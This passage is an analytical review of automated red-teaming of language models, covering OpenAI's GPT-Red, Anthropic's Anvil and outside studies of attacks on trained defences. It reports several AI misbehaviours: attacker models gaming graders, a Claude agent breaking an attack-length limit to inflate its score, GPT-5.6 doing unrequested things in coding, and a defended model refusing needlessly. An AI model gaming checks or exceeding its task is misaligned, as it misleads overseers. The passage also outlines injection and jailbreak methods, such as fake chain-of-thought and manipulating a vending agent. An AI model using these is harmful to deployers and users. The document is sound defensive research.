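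Wallace and colleagues also built three other kinds of scenario. In direct injections, a developer sets a rule that a program can check, such as never revealing a PIN, and the attacker writes a message to try to make the defender break the rule. In image attacks, GPT-Red uses an image generator to put hostile instructions into a picture or screenshot. In jailbreaks, the judge scores how close the defender's answer comes to the most harmful answer possible.

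GPT-Red can try drafts on the defender before submitting an attack. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it is allowed to change. Sometimes it also sees everything the defender did in response to a draft, and the probability the defender assigned to each word. It can write code to produce and test many drafts at once. In a separate experiment with an attacker that had no special training, revising drafts one after another worked better than making the same number of independent attempts.

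Several checks keep the attacks realistic. GPT-Red may change only one tool response or a few unprotected files, and it gets no reward if a program or a judge model finds that it broke the rules. In jailbreak scenarios, a filter rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and ask only for something superficial, such as a translation. Another filter rejects prompts that do not look like plausible conversations.

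Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers still found loopholes, commonly by exploiting ambiguous rules so that the grading program counted a reasonable answer as a violation. The players in OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment similarly exploited their simulation. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a later version of the direct-injection tests with less ambiguity and a grader harder to exploit.

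### Dips, checkpoints and mode collapse

The published training curves come from smaller controlled runs, not from GPT-Red's own training. In these runs, the attacker started as an internal model built to help with any request, and the defender was a smaller model from the GPT-5 series. The attacker had to make the defender break rules set by a developer.

During training, the attack success rate repeatedly rose and then dipped. Wallace and colleagues found that it dipped when the defender learned to resist a strategy, and the attacker then moved on to another. Simple attacks appeared early and more complex ones late, which suggests that the attacker was not just repeating itself.

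The curve alone could not rule out cycling, so the researchers also tested saved attackers and defenders from different points in training against each other. With few exceptions, later attackers did better against every version of the defender, a pattern that cycling would not produce.

The defender's resistance to direct injections also rose almost steadily in tests kept out of training. Together, these results look like an arms race, as Diao and colleagues' results did. But they come from a single type of task, and every attacker in the cross-time test came from the same run. As in KataGo's nine-round loop, such an arms race can still leave the defender vulnerable to an attacker from outside the loop.

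Defenders trained through self-play became robust faster and ended up more robust than defenders trained against a frozen attacker, even one that could test its drafts. But the frozen attackers had never been trained to attack, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the self-play attacker's continued learning and how much came from its greater skill. To find out, OpenAI would need to train a defender against a frozen copy of a fully trained attacker.

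The attacker's opponents also affected how varied its attacks were. When only the attacker learned, it became good at beating its training opponent but did worse than a self-play attacker against other defenders. It was also more likely to settle on a few strategies, and self-play against a single defender often led to the same mode collapse. Wallace and colleagues then trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders with different strengths. Attacks it found against one defender often failed against the others, so it had learned to look for each defender's particular weaknesses.

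This fits the results from AlphaStar's league and competitive fitness sharing. However, Wallace and colleagues judged the variety of GPT-Red's attacks by reading them, and report no count of tactics to compare with Self-RedTeam's.

### How much safer GPT-5.6 became

OpenAI used the finished GPT-Red to write injections, then included them in the reinforcement learning of GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol is the largest. Most of the published results are for Sol or for GPT-5.6 without naming a version:

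| Test of GPT-5.6 | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Direct injections by GPT-Red | 0.05% |
| Direct injections that imitate the defender's own reasoning | 4.1% |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red | 3.77% |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a type of task kept out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Indirect injections that people wrote for an earlier competition | None |

The first figure comes from Wallace and colleagues' announcement, and the third from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). The smaller models, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol on indirect injections, at 3.32% and 2.94%.

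The largest gain was against fake chain-of-thought attacks (second row). GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them, and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. An early version of GPT-Red found these attacks, though other researchers also discovered them independently.

The low success rates for GPT-Red are per attempt, and attackers can try more than once. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds would be about 1% for direct injections and 54% for indirect ones. Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, but indirect injections are still clearly the larger problem.

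It is hard to know how much of the gain came from GPT-Red. OpenAI did not publish results for a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-5.6 differs from GPT-5.1, the model it was compared with, in many other ways. Earlier versions of GPT-Red also helped train previous models, starting with GPT-5.2 according to the paper by Wallace and colleagues, but with GPT-5.3 according to their announcement.

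That discrepancy affects how to read an older set of tests, in which OpenAI measured resistance to known injections:

| Where the injection appears | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected apps, such as e-mail | 64.9% | 97.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Search results and function calls | 42.3% | 56.8% | 69.7% | Not reported | 91.0% |

Most of the improvement in connected apps came between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. If the earlier attackers were first used for GPT-5.3, that improvement had another cause. The increase from 69.7% to 91.0% in search results and function calls is better evidence for the loop because it came while OpenAI was training stronger attackers, but other safety training could have contributed.

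Wallace and colleagues also checked whether GPT-5.6 had become safer only by refusing more or doing less. They found that its normal capabilities were unaffected and concluded that its robustness did not come from refusing legitimate requests by default. Their announcement gives no scores for these tests, so readers cannot tell how small a loss the tests could have detected.

### GPT-Red is only one attacker

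A success rate of 0.05% for GPT-Red does not mean that other attackers would do as badly. GPT-5.6 trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so a test against GPT-Red is partly a test against its training partner. Wallace and colleagues tried to make such tests harder in several ways:

- They ranked a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they succeeded, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half.
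- They kept one dataset from each broad area, such as web search, out of training.
- They kept all agentic coding tasks out of this part of the training.
- They let GPT-Red attack GPT-5.6 in scenarios from a public competition, with the chance to test drafts.
- They replayed attacks that human contestants had written in that competition.

GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of the first three tests, and 89% in one of them. This is good evidence that it learned more than a list of known attacks. But about 10% to 50% of attacks still succeeded, depending on the test, which is much higher than a reader would expect from the headline figure. The stronger half of the attacks was designed to be difficult, and grading errors can keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%.

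In the fourth test, GPT-Red could revise an attack after seeing it fail against GPT-5.6, but its weights stayed fixed and it had not trained against GPT-5.6. An attacker trained specifically to beat GPT-5.6 might find weaknesses that GPT-Red missed, as happened with KataGo.

The replayed human attacks are the weakest evidence, even though none of them worked. People wrote them for older models and could not change them when they failed against GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues also point out that people may think of whole classes of attack that GPT-Red does not try.

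In some ways, however, GPT-Red is a tougher opponent than most real attackers. It can see the user's latest message and the probability the model assigned to each word of its response, which outsiders rarely know. The tests also leave out the extra safeguards in OpenAI's products, so an attack that works in the tests might fail in practice.

The loop's benefits may also be narrow. Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has so far had less training on jailbreaks, images and attacks that build up over several turns. When OpenAI tested jailbreaks over several turns without its other safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as GPT-5.5. The gains on injections were much larger, which one would expect if defenders learn mainly from the attacks they meet, as those in Self-RedTeam and AdvGame did.

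OpenAI also used over 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for jailbreaks that work on many requests. Resistance to attacks is only one part of safety, however. In coding tasks, GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to do things the user had not asked for, although this remained rare.

Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes about prompt injection, said in July 2026 that such training seems to make attacks much harder. He still advised against using a model in any system where a successful injection could do irreversible damage.

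### Which of GPT-Red's abilities grew

GPT-Red became a better attacker. In a replica of the public competition, it found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios and goals differed from those it had trained on.

The gap between 84% and 13% overstates what training alone achieved, because some of it came from the chance to test attacks on the defender. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human contestants when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts on the defender. GPT-Red did better still.

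In a smaller but fairer comparison, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same tools to try to make a coding agent leak private data in 10 scenarios. Both could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. Over three runs each, they made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Since GPT-Red had started as GPT-5.5, the difference is good evidence that training increased its attack skill, although 10 scenarios is a small number.

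GPT-Red's attacks also worked outside a test environment. Vendy, an AI agent built by Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and deals with customers through a messaging app. After practising on a simulation of Vendy, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. This was a single demonstration, so it doesn't show how often such attacks would work.

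OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. According to Wallace and colleagues, this keeps the malicious skills they trained into it away from attackers while still letting other models learn from its attacks. GPT-5.6 practised resisting injections rather than writing them, so it had less opportunity to learn how to attack than Self-RedTeam's defender, which shares its weights with the attacker. The remaining danger is that someone could steal or misuse GPT-Red itself.

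We don't know whether GPT-Red became better at hacking, because Wallace and colleagues do not report any test of its ability to find or exploit flaws in software. It writes and runs code and plans over many steps, so it is the kind of attacker most likely to develop this skill. But even in its data-theft tests, it had to persuade another model to leak the data.

OpenAI's researchers do not report scores for GPT-Red's general abilities either. During its training, they mixed in tasks from OpenAI's standard reinforcement learning to keep the model good at following instructions, working interactively on code and being honest. This suggests they were more worried about losing general ability than hopeful of gaining it. A higher score on a coding test would not by itself show that learning to attack had helped, because the standard tasks could also have raised it. OpenAI would need a control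 like Diao and colleagues', which here would be another copy of GPT-5.5 trained on the same standard tasks without any attacks.

GPT-5.6 became more capable than GPT-5.5 in some areas, including cybersecurity, where OpenAI calls the gain "a meaningful step up". But resisting GPT-Red's injections was one of a wide range of tasks GPT-5.6 trained on, and OpenAI does not credit the injections with any of the increase in capability. OpenAI's claim that normal capabilities were unaffected suggests there was no large loss, but it is not evidence of a gain.

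### Is there a flywheel?

Wallace and colleagues call their method a flywheel for safety, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier. They say a strong attacker makes the next GPT model more robust. That model then gives the next attacker a better opponent to learn from, and the stronger attacker helps train a still more robust model.

OpenAI has shown the first part of this cycle at full scale. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and its attacks then helped to train GPT-5.6. The attacker and its defenders improved together during GPT-Red's own training, but that training had finished before GPT-5.6 was trained on its attacks, so GPT-Red did not adapt to GPT-5.6. The next step, in which GPT-5.6 makes a later attacker stronger, was still a forecast when OpenAI published the work.

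Earlier models offer some support for the forecast. Over about six months, OpenAI trained a series of increasingly strong attackers and used them on successive GPT models, each of which was more robust than the last. On OpenAI's hardest test of direct injections, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as the company's best model from four months earlier. However, each new attacker also used more computation than the one before, so the improvement may have come from the extra computation rather than from better opponents.

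Game theory also gives a reason for doubt, since a more robust opponent does not always provide a better learning signal. Wallace and colleagues do not name their training algorithm, but under GRPO, for example, a group of attempts with no success would provide no learning signal. GPT-Red's direct injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 0.05% of the time. At that rate, 99.6% of groups of eight attempts would contain no success, as would 97% of groups of 64. At the 3.77% rate for indirect injections, 74% of groups of eight would contain no success.

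OpenAI's design has several ways around this problem. An attacker that can revise its drafts should succeed more often with its final attack than with a typical attempt. The probabilities that the defender assigns to each word can show that a failed draft came close to succeeding. OpenAI can also keep weaker models among the opponents, so that the attacker always has one it can beat while it looks for a way past the strongest. These measures make the flywheel more plausible but don't guarantee that it will continue.

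Later results are encouraging but not detailed enough to settle the question. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra is significantly more robust to prompt injections than GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports significantly better resistance to jailbreaks, including over longer exchanges, which OpenAI checked partly with its latest internal attackers.

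This is what a working flywheel should produce. But the overview gives no success rates, doesn't mention GPT-Red, and attributes the gains in robustness to new training techniques it doesn't describe. To test the flywheel directly, OpenAI could train one attacker against GPT-5.6 and another, with the same amount of compute, against only older models. If the first attacker did better against models that neither had trained against, the more robust model would have been the better training opponent.

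Astra is also the first model that OpenAI rates as critical in cybersecurity capability, the highest level in its risk framework. With suitable tools, it can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. A red-teaming loop might produce this kind of wider offensive skill, but OpenAI reports no evidence that red-teaming caused it, and a general advance in coding and reasoning could have the same effect.

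### Anthropic's Anvil

Anthropic has automated much of its red-teaming without training a special attacker. Its system, Anvil, runs many copies of its Claude model in parallel, according to *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news outlet 智东西. Each copy tries to get past another model's safeguards and adjusts its requests based on what happens. Researchers can suggest starting strategies.

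Many of these safeguards are classifiers, separate programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper from Anthropic, reports that in more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming against an earlier version, no attack got answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as an unprotected model's. The classifiers refused only 0.05% of real traffic, so they wrongly refused very few requests.

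Anthropic compared Anvil with human testers in three areas:

| Test | Human testers | Anvil |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on biological weapons: 8 questions, each with 3 generations of classifier | Equalled Anvil in 1 of 24 cases | Found a more serious jailbreak in 23 of 24 cases |
| Hacking tasks: 24 combinations of task and model | 11 successes reported in 22 attempted | 24 successes |
| Requests needed for the first substantial leak of a model's hidden reasoning | About 102,200 | 435 |

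Anvil's lead in the hacking tests is less certain than it looks. Anthropic rejected nine of the human testers' 11 successes because the testers had used a less protected model to write or run some of the code. That rule is sensible for measuring one model's safeguards, but a real attacker would not have to follow it, so the nine rejected attacks might be just as dangerous as the accepted ones.

The number of requests before a first success also depends heavily on luck, so it is more reliable to compare what each side had achieved after about 102,200 requests. By then, the human testers had just found their first substantial leak, while Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of 76 tasks. The worst leaks each side found were about equally serious, so Anvil's advantage was in speed and coverage.

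People still found more strategies than Anvil did. Claude sorted samples of the attacks on the biological safeguards into 54 strategies. Humans and Anvil both used 30 of these, humans alone used 18, and Anvil alone used six. Anvil got higher average scores than humans with 21 of the shared strategies, so it was often better at carrying out the same idea. But a developer who relied only on Anvil would have missed a third of the known strategies. This is direct evidence for the concern that Wallace and colleagues raise about GPT-Red.

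Anthropic ran these comparisons itself. As Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* (2026) notes, the company presented no independent validation when it first released the result on biological safeguards in October. That result also let Anthropic declare that it had met a goal in its safety plan about three months early.

Anvil's loop seems to improve only the defender. Anthropic improves the classifiers and uses Anvil to test them again, but Anvil relies mainly on Claude's existing ability to reason and act as an agent, and 智东西 describes no training that rewards Claude for successful attacks. Testing Claude before and after a round should therefore show no change, as in Digital Red Queen.

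Anvil's attack skill can still grow. Anthropic found that Anvil usually succeeds more often when it runs on a more capable Claude model. Here general ability increases attack skill, while the worry about red-teaming loops is that training in attack will increase general ability. The tools around the model also matter. With a similar budget, Anvil completed 118 of 124 hacking tasks, while Anthropic's previous best system completed 75.

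An outsider would find it hard to copy Anvil with a normal Claude account. When Anthropic left the usual safeguards on for the attacking model, the safeguards blocked 97% of its red-teaming sessions, 85% of them at the first request. Anthropic did not specially train an unrestricted attacking model, but like OpenAI, it therefore depends on keeping other people from using one. Someone with a strong model that lacks such safeguards would not face this obstacle.

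The defences did improve over successive versions. Anthropic measured how many requests Anvil, an attacker that could adapt, needed before half of its sessions succeeded against the classifiers that prevent leaks of hidden reasoning. The number roughly tripled, rising from 2,631 to 9,003 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 1,254 to 3,764 for Claude Fable 5.1.

The improvement looked much larger in a test that replayed fixed attacks. The share of attacks that the classifiers missed fell from 31.5% to 0.4%, a nearly 80-fold improvement. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the contrast is a reason to distrust tests in which the attacker cannot respond to a new defence. GPT-5.6's perfect score against old human attacks also came from a test of this kind.

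In real use, the success rate of attempts to extract hidden reasoning also fell, from 18.6% to 8.1% for Claude Opus 5 and from 33.8% to zero for Fable 5.1. Anthropic introduced other protections in the same period and does not credit Anvil with the whole improvement.

Agents can also do the defender's work. Skye and Eam's *Blue-teaming AI Through Safety Hillclimbing* (2026), inspired by Anvil, gave an OpenAI model 12 hours to improve a small open model that had been altered to stop it refusing requests. The agent wrote training examples, tested the results and tried again. On questions it had not used during development, judgements of harmful assistance fell from 470 out of 663 to one. Needless refusals rose from none to 25 out of 348, or about 7%, exceeding the researchers' limit of five percentage points. The version the agent chose had stayed within that limit on the practice questions,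 so even a loop that explicitly penalises excessive refusals can miss the problem until somebody tests the model on new questions.

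## Tests of trained defenders by attackers from outside the loop

The developers of these loops did most of the testing themselves, often with attackers that had helped train the defender. Such tests cannot rule out an exploitable equilibrium, which only an outsider's attack would expose. The direct test is to freeze the defender and have it attacked by someone who took no part in its training, as researchers did with the repaired versions of KataGo.

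If an outside attacker keeps succeeding, the defender is exploitable, but a failed attack may mean either that the defender is robust or that the attacker lacked skill, time or access. A success rate means little without the number of tries and the kind of access the attacker had. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how a change to the input would affect the output. In a black-box attack, it can only send inputs and see the responses, sometimes with the probability of each word.

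### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, typically after testing with known attacks or weak automated ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attackers, which adjust to the defence's responses, and got past most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

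Four of the 12 defences rely on training a model against attacks:

| Defence | Protects against | Outside attacker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreaks | Language model trained by reinforcement learning | 100% of attacks succeeded |
| StruQ | Prompt injections | Language model trained by reinforcement learning | Every attack tested succeeded |
| Meta SecAlign | Prompt injections | Automated search | 96% succeeded, compared with 2% in the developers' own test |
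| Data Sentinel | Prompt injections | Language model trained by reinforcement learning | The attacker got past it in every case |

The trained attackers learned with GRPO against the frozen defence. For each case, they ran 32 sessions of five tries and received a score after every try. Against Data Sentinel, the first attacks all failed with similarly low scores. Midway through training, the attacker found a few attacks that partly worked, and then it improved quickly. Stopping the test early would have made the defence look robust.

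Meta SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with extra training to resist injections, so a comparison of the two shows what that training achieved. Nasr and colleagues used 80 test cases and let the search make up to 800 queries in each. The median in the last column covers only the cases in which the search succeeded:

| Model | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search | Median queries before success |
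|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |

The training cut the fixed attack's success rate to a seventh of what it had been, but the adaptive attacker needed only about 2.6 times as many queries as before. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the adaptive attacker's search still succeeded against it in three quarters of cases.

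These results are weaker evidence about attacker–defender loops than the rates suggest. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign were trained on attacks that did not keep adapting to the defender. Nasr and colleagues compare them with image classifiers, where training against fixed attacks also failed. Searching for new attacks throughout training did work there, but it protected only against the kinds of attack included in the search. Data Sentinel is closer to a loop, because its developers used a min–max objective to prepare it for an adaptive attacker. It also failed, but it is a single case, and it screens inputs for another model instead of doing the user's work itself.

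People were more successful than the automated search. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that the search also attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. That comparison favours the humans, since many people tried each scenario and the search had one run. The best individual to attempt all 29 succeeded in 75%.

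### A public competition against 13 models

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger competition, whose scenarios OpenAI later used to compare GPT-Red with people. Gray Swan, a company that sells AI red-teaming, ran it with support from AI developers and the UK and US governments' AI institutes. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models that were using software tools, writing code or operating a computer. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once.

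The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found at least one working attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and on Opus in 13 of them.

Attacks on Opus probably succeeded much more often in some scenarios than in others. The 12,000 attempts average about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had the average 0.5% chance of success, independent of the others, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have had at least one success. Fewer did, though this may be partly because participants did not spread their attempts evenly.

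For every model, successful attacks rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of attacks when the competition ended.

Dziemian and colleagues also replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on which one was attacked. None of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Opus. If this pattern holds for trained attackers, an attacker should learn more widely useful skills by training against a strong defender than a weak one, provided it wins often enough to learn.

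Developers have since replaced all the leading models in this competition, so the rates are out of date. Gray Swan has repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the AI developer Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

### Attack algorithms written by AI agents

*Claudini* (2026) used AI agents to improve algorithms that search for white-box attacks. The agents wrote each version, tested it on a computing cluster and used the results to plan the next one, mostly without human help. They started with more than 30 published algorithms, and a typical run had about 100 rounds.

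Meta SecAlign was again a target. The best algorithms from two agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on Kimi K2.6, succeeded in all 50 test cases. The best published algorithm, after automatic tuning, succeeded in 82%. The task was easier than in Nasr and colleagues' test, because the attacker only had to make the model produce a particular word. However, the agents had developed their algorithms on smaller, unrelated models and never tried them on SecAlign.

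Each attack could use up to 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. That many would take about an hour on a chip that sustains 3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible rate for data-centre hardware.

The other target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that screens messages for dangerous content. The agents' best algorithm succeeded 80% of the time on 40 dangerous requests that they had not used in development, compared with 47.5% for the best published algorithm.

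Most of the progress came from combining and tuning published methods, and Claude did much worse without the library. As in Digital Red Queen, the programs improved while the agents' weights stayed the same. The agents also exploited their scoring system. After about 95 rounds, one running on Claude began to break the attack-length limit and search for lucky random starting points. Its score improved, but its results on new requests did not.

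### Do these tests overstate the risk?

One can object that real attackers rarely have such favourable conditions, and Dziemian and colleagues make a large part of this argument. Their participants saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action the agent had to take. The organisers asked developers to switch off the filters that normally screen inputs and outputs. Ten of the 13 models also ran without step-by-step reasoning. In a later test on Kimi K2, reasoning reduced the success rate of replayed attacks from 35% to 30%.

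The reply is strongest against *Claudini*, since its attacks need the target's weights. Anyone can download the two models it attacked, but OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private.

Meta SecAlign is weaker against Nasr and colleagues' search, which got past it without access to its weights, typically within a few dozen queries. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search also succeeded at least 90% of the time against three of the four filters tested. The fourth, PIGuard, limited the search to a 71% success rate, but with it in place the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 74% to 39%.

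The design of the whole system may offer better protection. Nasr and colleagues did not test designs in which the agent fixes its plan before reading any outside content, because attacks on them were guaranteed to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. But these designs suit a limited range of tasks. For example, an agent that has to act on whatever an e-mail asks for cannot plan every step in advance.

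Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks. That is too strong if it means nobody could do better, because the three-week competition was still producing successes at a steady rate, and a real attacker could take longer or spread an attack over several exchanges. A three-week public bug bounty described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* should come closer to real conditions, because it targets agents in the software that companies deploy.

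### How the capability gap affects success

In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how attack success depends on the abilities of the attacker and the target. They tested more than 600 pairs, drawn from 22 attackers and 29 targets. They first removed the attackers' safety training so that refusals to take part would not distort the results. Each attacker made up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, using established jailbreak methods. ASR here is the share of requests for which at least one try succeeded, using the method that worked best for that pair.

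Panfilov and colleagues measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. They converted both scores and success rates to logits:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

A score of 50% has a logit of 0, 80% has 1.39, and 90% has 2.20. The capability gap is the attacker's logit minus the target's. The median line across targets, leaving out a few poor fits, is

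logit(ASR) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

Suppose an attacker scores 62%, like the strongest one in the study, and its target scores 80%. Their logits are 0.49 and 1.39, so the gap is −0.90. The formula gives −1.55 − 0.79 = −2.34, which converts back to an ASR of about 9%. The same attacker should do as follows against other targets:

| Target's score | Capability gap | Predicted ASR |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.90 | 68% |
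| 62% | 0 | 31% |
| 80% | −0.90 | 9% |
| 90% | −1.71 | 2% |

Panfilov and colleagues say that attack success falls sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. On the median line, success falls fastest slightly earlier, where the attack success rate is 50% and the attacker is still ahead by 0.46. For example, an attacker would need to score about 72% to have an even chance against a target that scores 62%.

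The pattern also held for more capable reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. A curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets closely predicted their results.

However, safety training can move a target away from the line. Four early Llama models were much harder to attack than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that three of them refused too readily and that the fourth had gone through adversarial training. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues found a weak correlation (−0.31) between a model's score on graduate-level science questions and attackers' success. With 13 models, that correlation could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar science scores, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

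Training can also make an attacker much better than its general ability suggests. It raised the success rate of Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker against GPT-4.1 from 60% to 91%, a gain of 1.91 in logits. On the median line, an untrained attacker would have to raise its capability logit by 1.10 to gain as much, for example by going from 50% to 75% on MMLU-Pro. The comparison is rough because the two studies ran their attacks differently. The programs that beat KataGo are a more extreme case, because amateur Go players can beat those programs.

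### Why developers need stronger attackers

If the line holds, an attacker that stays the same will run out of successes to learn from as its targets improve. Suppose the attacker that scores 62% trains with GRPO in groups of eight attempts. If all requests are equally hard and the attempts are independent, the chance that a group contains no success is

(1 − ASR)^(8/25)

That is 89% against a target with the same score, 97% against one that scores 80%, and over 99% against one that scores 90%. If a few requests are easy and the rest are hopeless, the attacker learns from the easy ones, but more than 90% of its groups contain no success against the target that scores 80%. A loop can avoid this only if training improves the attacker fast enough to keep up with the target.

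Panfilov and colleagues apply the same reasoning to people. They assume that a human red-teamer would score 89.8% on MMLU-Pro, and predict an attack success rate of about 11% against a model that scores 95%. They therefore expect human red-teaming to become less effective as models pass human ability. This forecast is much less secure than the results for models, because an exam score is a poor measure of a person's skill at finding weaknesses. Panfilov and colleagues also acknowledge that people reuse what worked on one harmful request when they try another.

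The line gives developers a reason to build attackers from their strongest models, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red. But doing so adds attack training to the model whose other abilities would do the most damage if someone stole or misused it.

Developers who test with weaker attackers risk missing attacks that outsiders will soon be able to carry out. By the median formula, a deployed model that scores 62% faces an ASR of 31% from an equally capable attacker. When attackers that score 80% become available, the ASR rises to 68%, even though the deployed model has not changed. Developers therefore have reason to retest older systems when a much stronger open model is released.

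Panfilov and colleagues also found that attackers' success correlated most strongly with their scores in subjects such as psychology, and less strongly with their scores in science and mathematics. This fits the idea that jailbreaking has more in common with persuasion than with mathematics, but it does not show that knowing psychology makes a model a better attacker, because capable models tend to do well in every subject. The result is still a reason to test whether attackers become better at manipulating people as they are trained.

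### When safety scores track general ability

If more capable models are harder to attack, a falling ASR may reflect general progress instead of better safety training. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for this problem in many kinds of safety test. They combined chat models' results on 12 ability tests into one score per model, then correlated that score with the results of each safety test. A positive correlation means that more capable models did better on the safety test:

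| Test of resistance to attack | Correlation with general ability |
|---|---|
| ANLI: questions written to fool earlier models | 0.82 |
| AdvGLUE: questions with misleading changes in wording | 0.66 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | −0.31 |
| Jailbreaks written by an attacking model (TAP) | −0.43 |
| Text strings found with a model's weights (GCG) | −0.28 |

People built ANLI over several rounds by writing attacks that fooled the best models of the time. By 2024 it mainly measured general ability. It correlated with the ability score as strongly as mathematics scores on the SAT and the ACT, two US college admission tests, correlate with each other. A fixed set of prompt injections could also come to measure general ability, so that a new model passes because it understands text better, whether or not anybody trained it to resist attacks.

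In Ren and colleagues' sample, more capable models were somewhat easier to jailbreak, contrary to Panfilov and colleagues' finding. Panfilov and colleagues cite this work as agreeing with theirs, but Ren and colleagues scored the share of attacks that failed, so their negative correlations mean that more capable models tended to resist fewer attacks.

Both findings could be right. Ren and colleagues replayed attacks made for other models, while Panfilov and colleagues' attackers adapted to each target. A weak model can also seem safe because it cannot give a useful answer to a harmful request. Greater ability might therefore make a jailbroken model more dangerous at first, and later make the model better at recognising an attack.

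Neither correlation shows that ability causes the change in safety. Newer models often have both more ability and more safety training, so ability and safety can rise together even if neither affects the other. Developers also cannot predict what a loop will do to one model by comparing different models. A low correlation does not make a safety test good, since a test scored at random would also have one. To credit a loop with a gain in safety, a developer would need a control model trained without the loop and an adaptive outside attacker to test both models.
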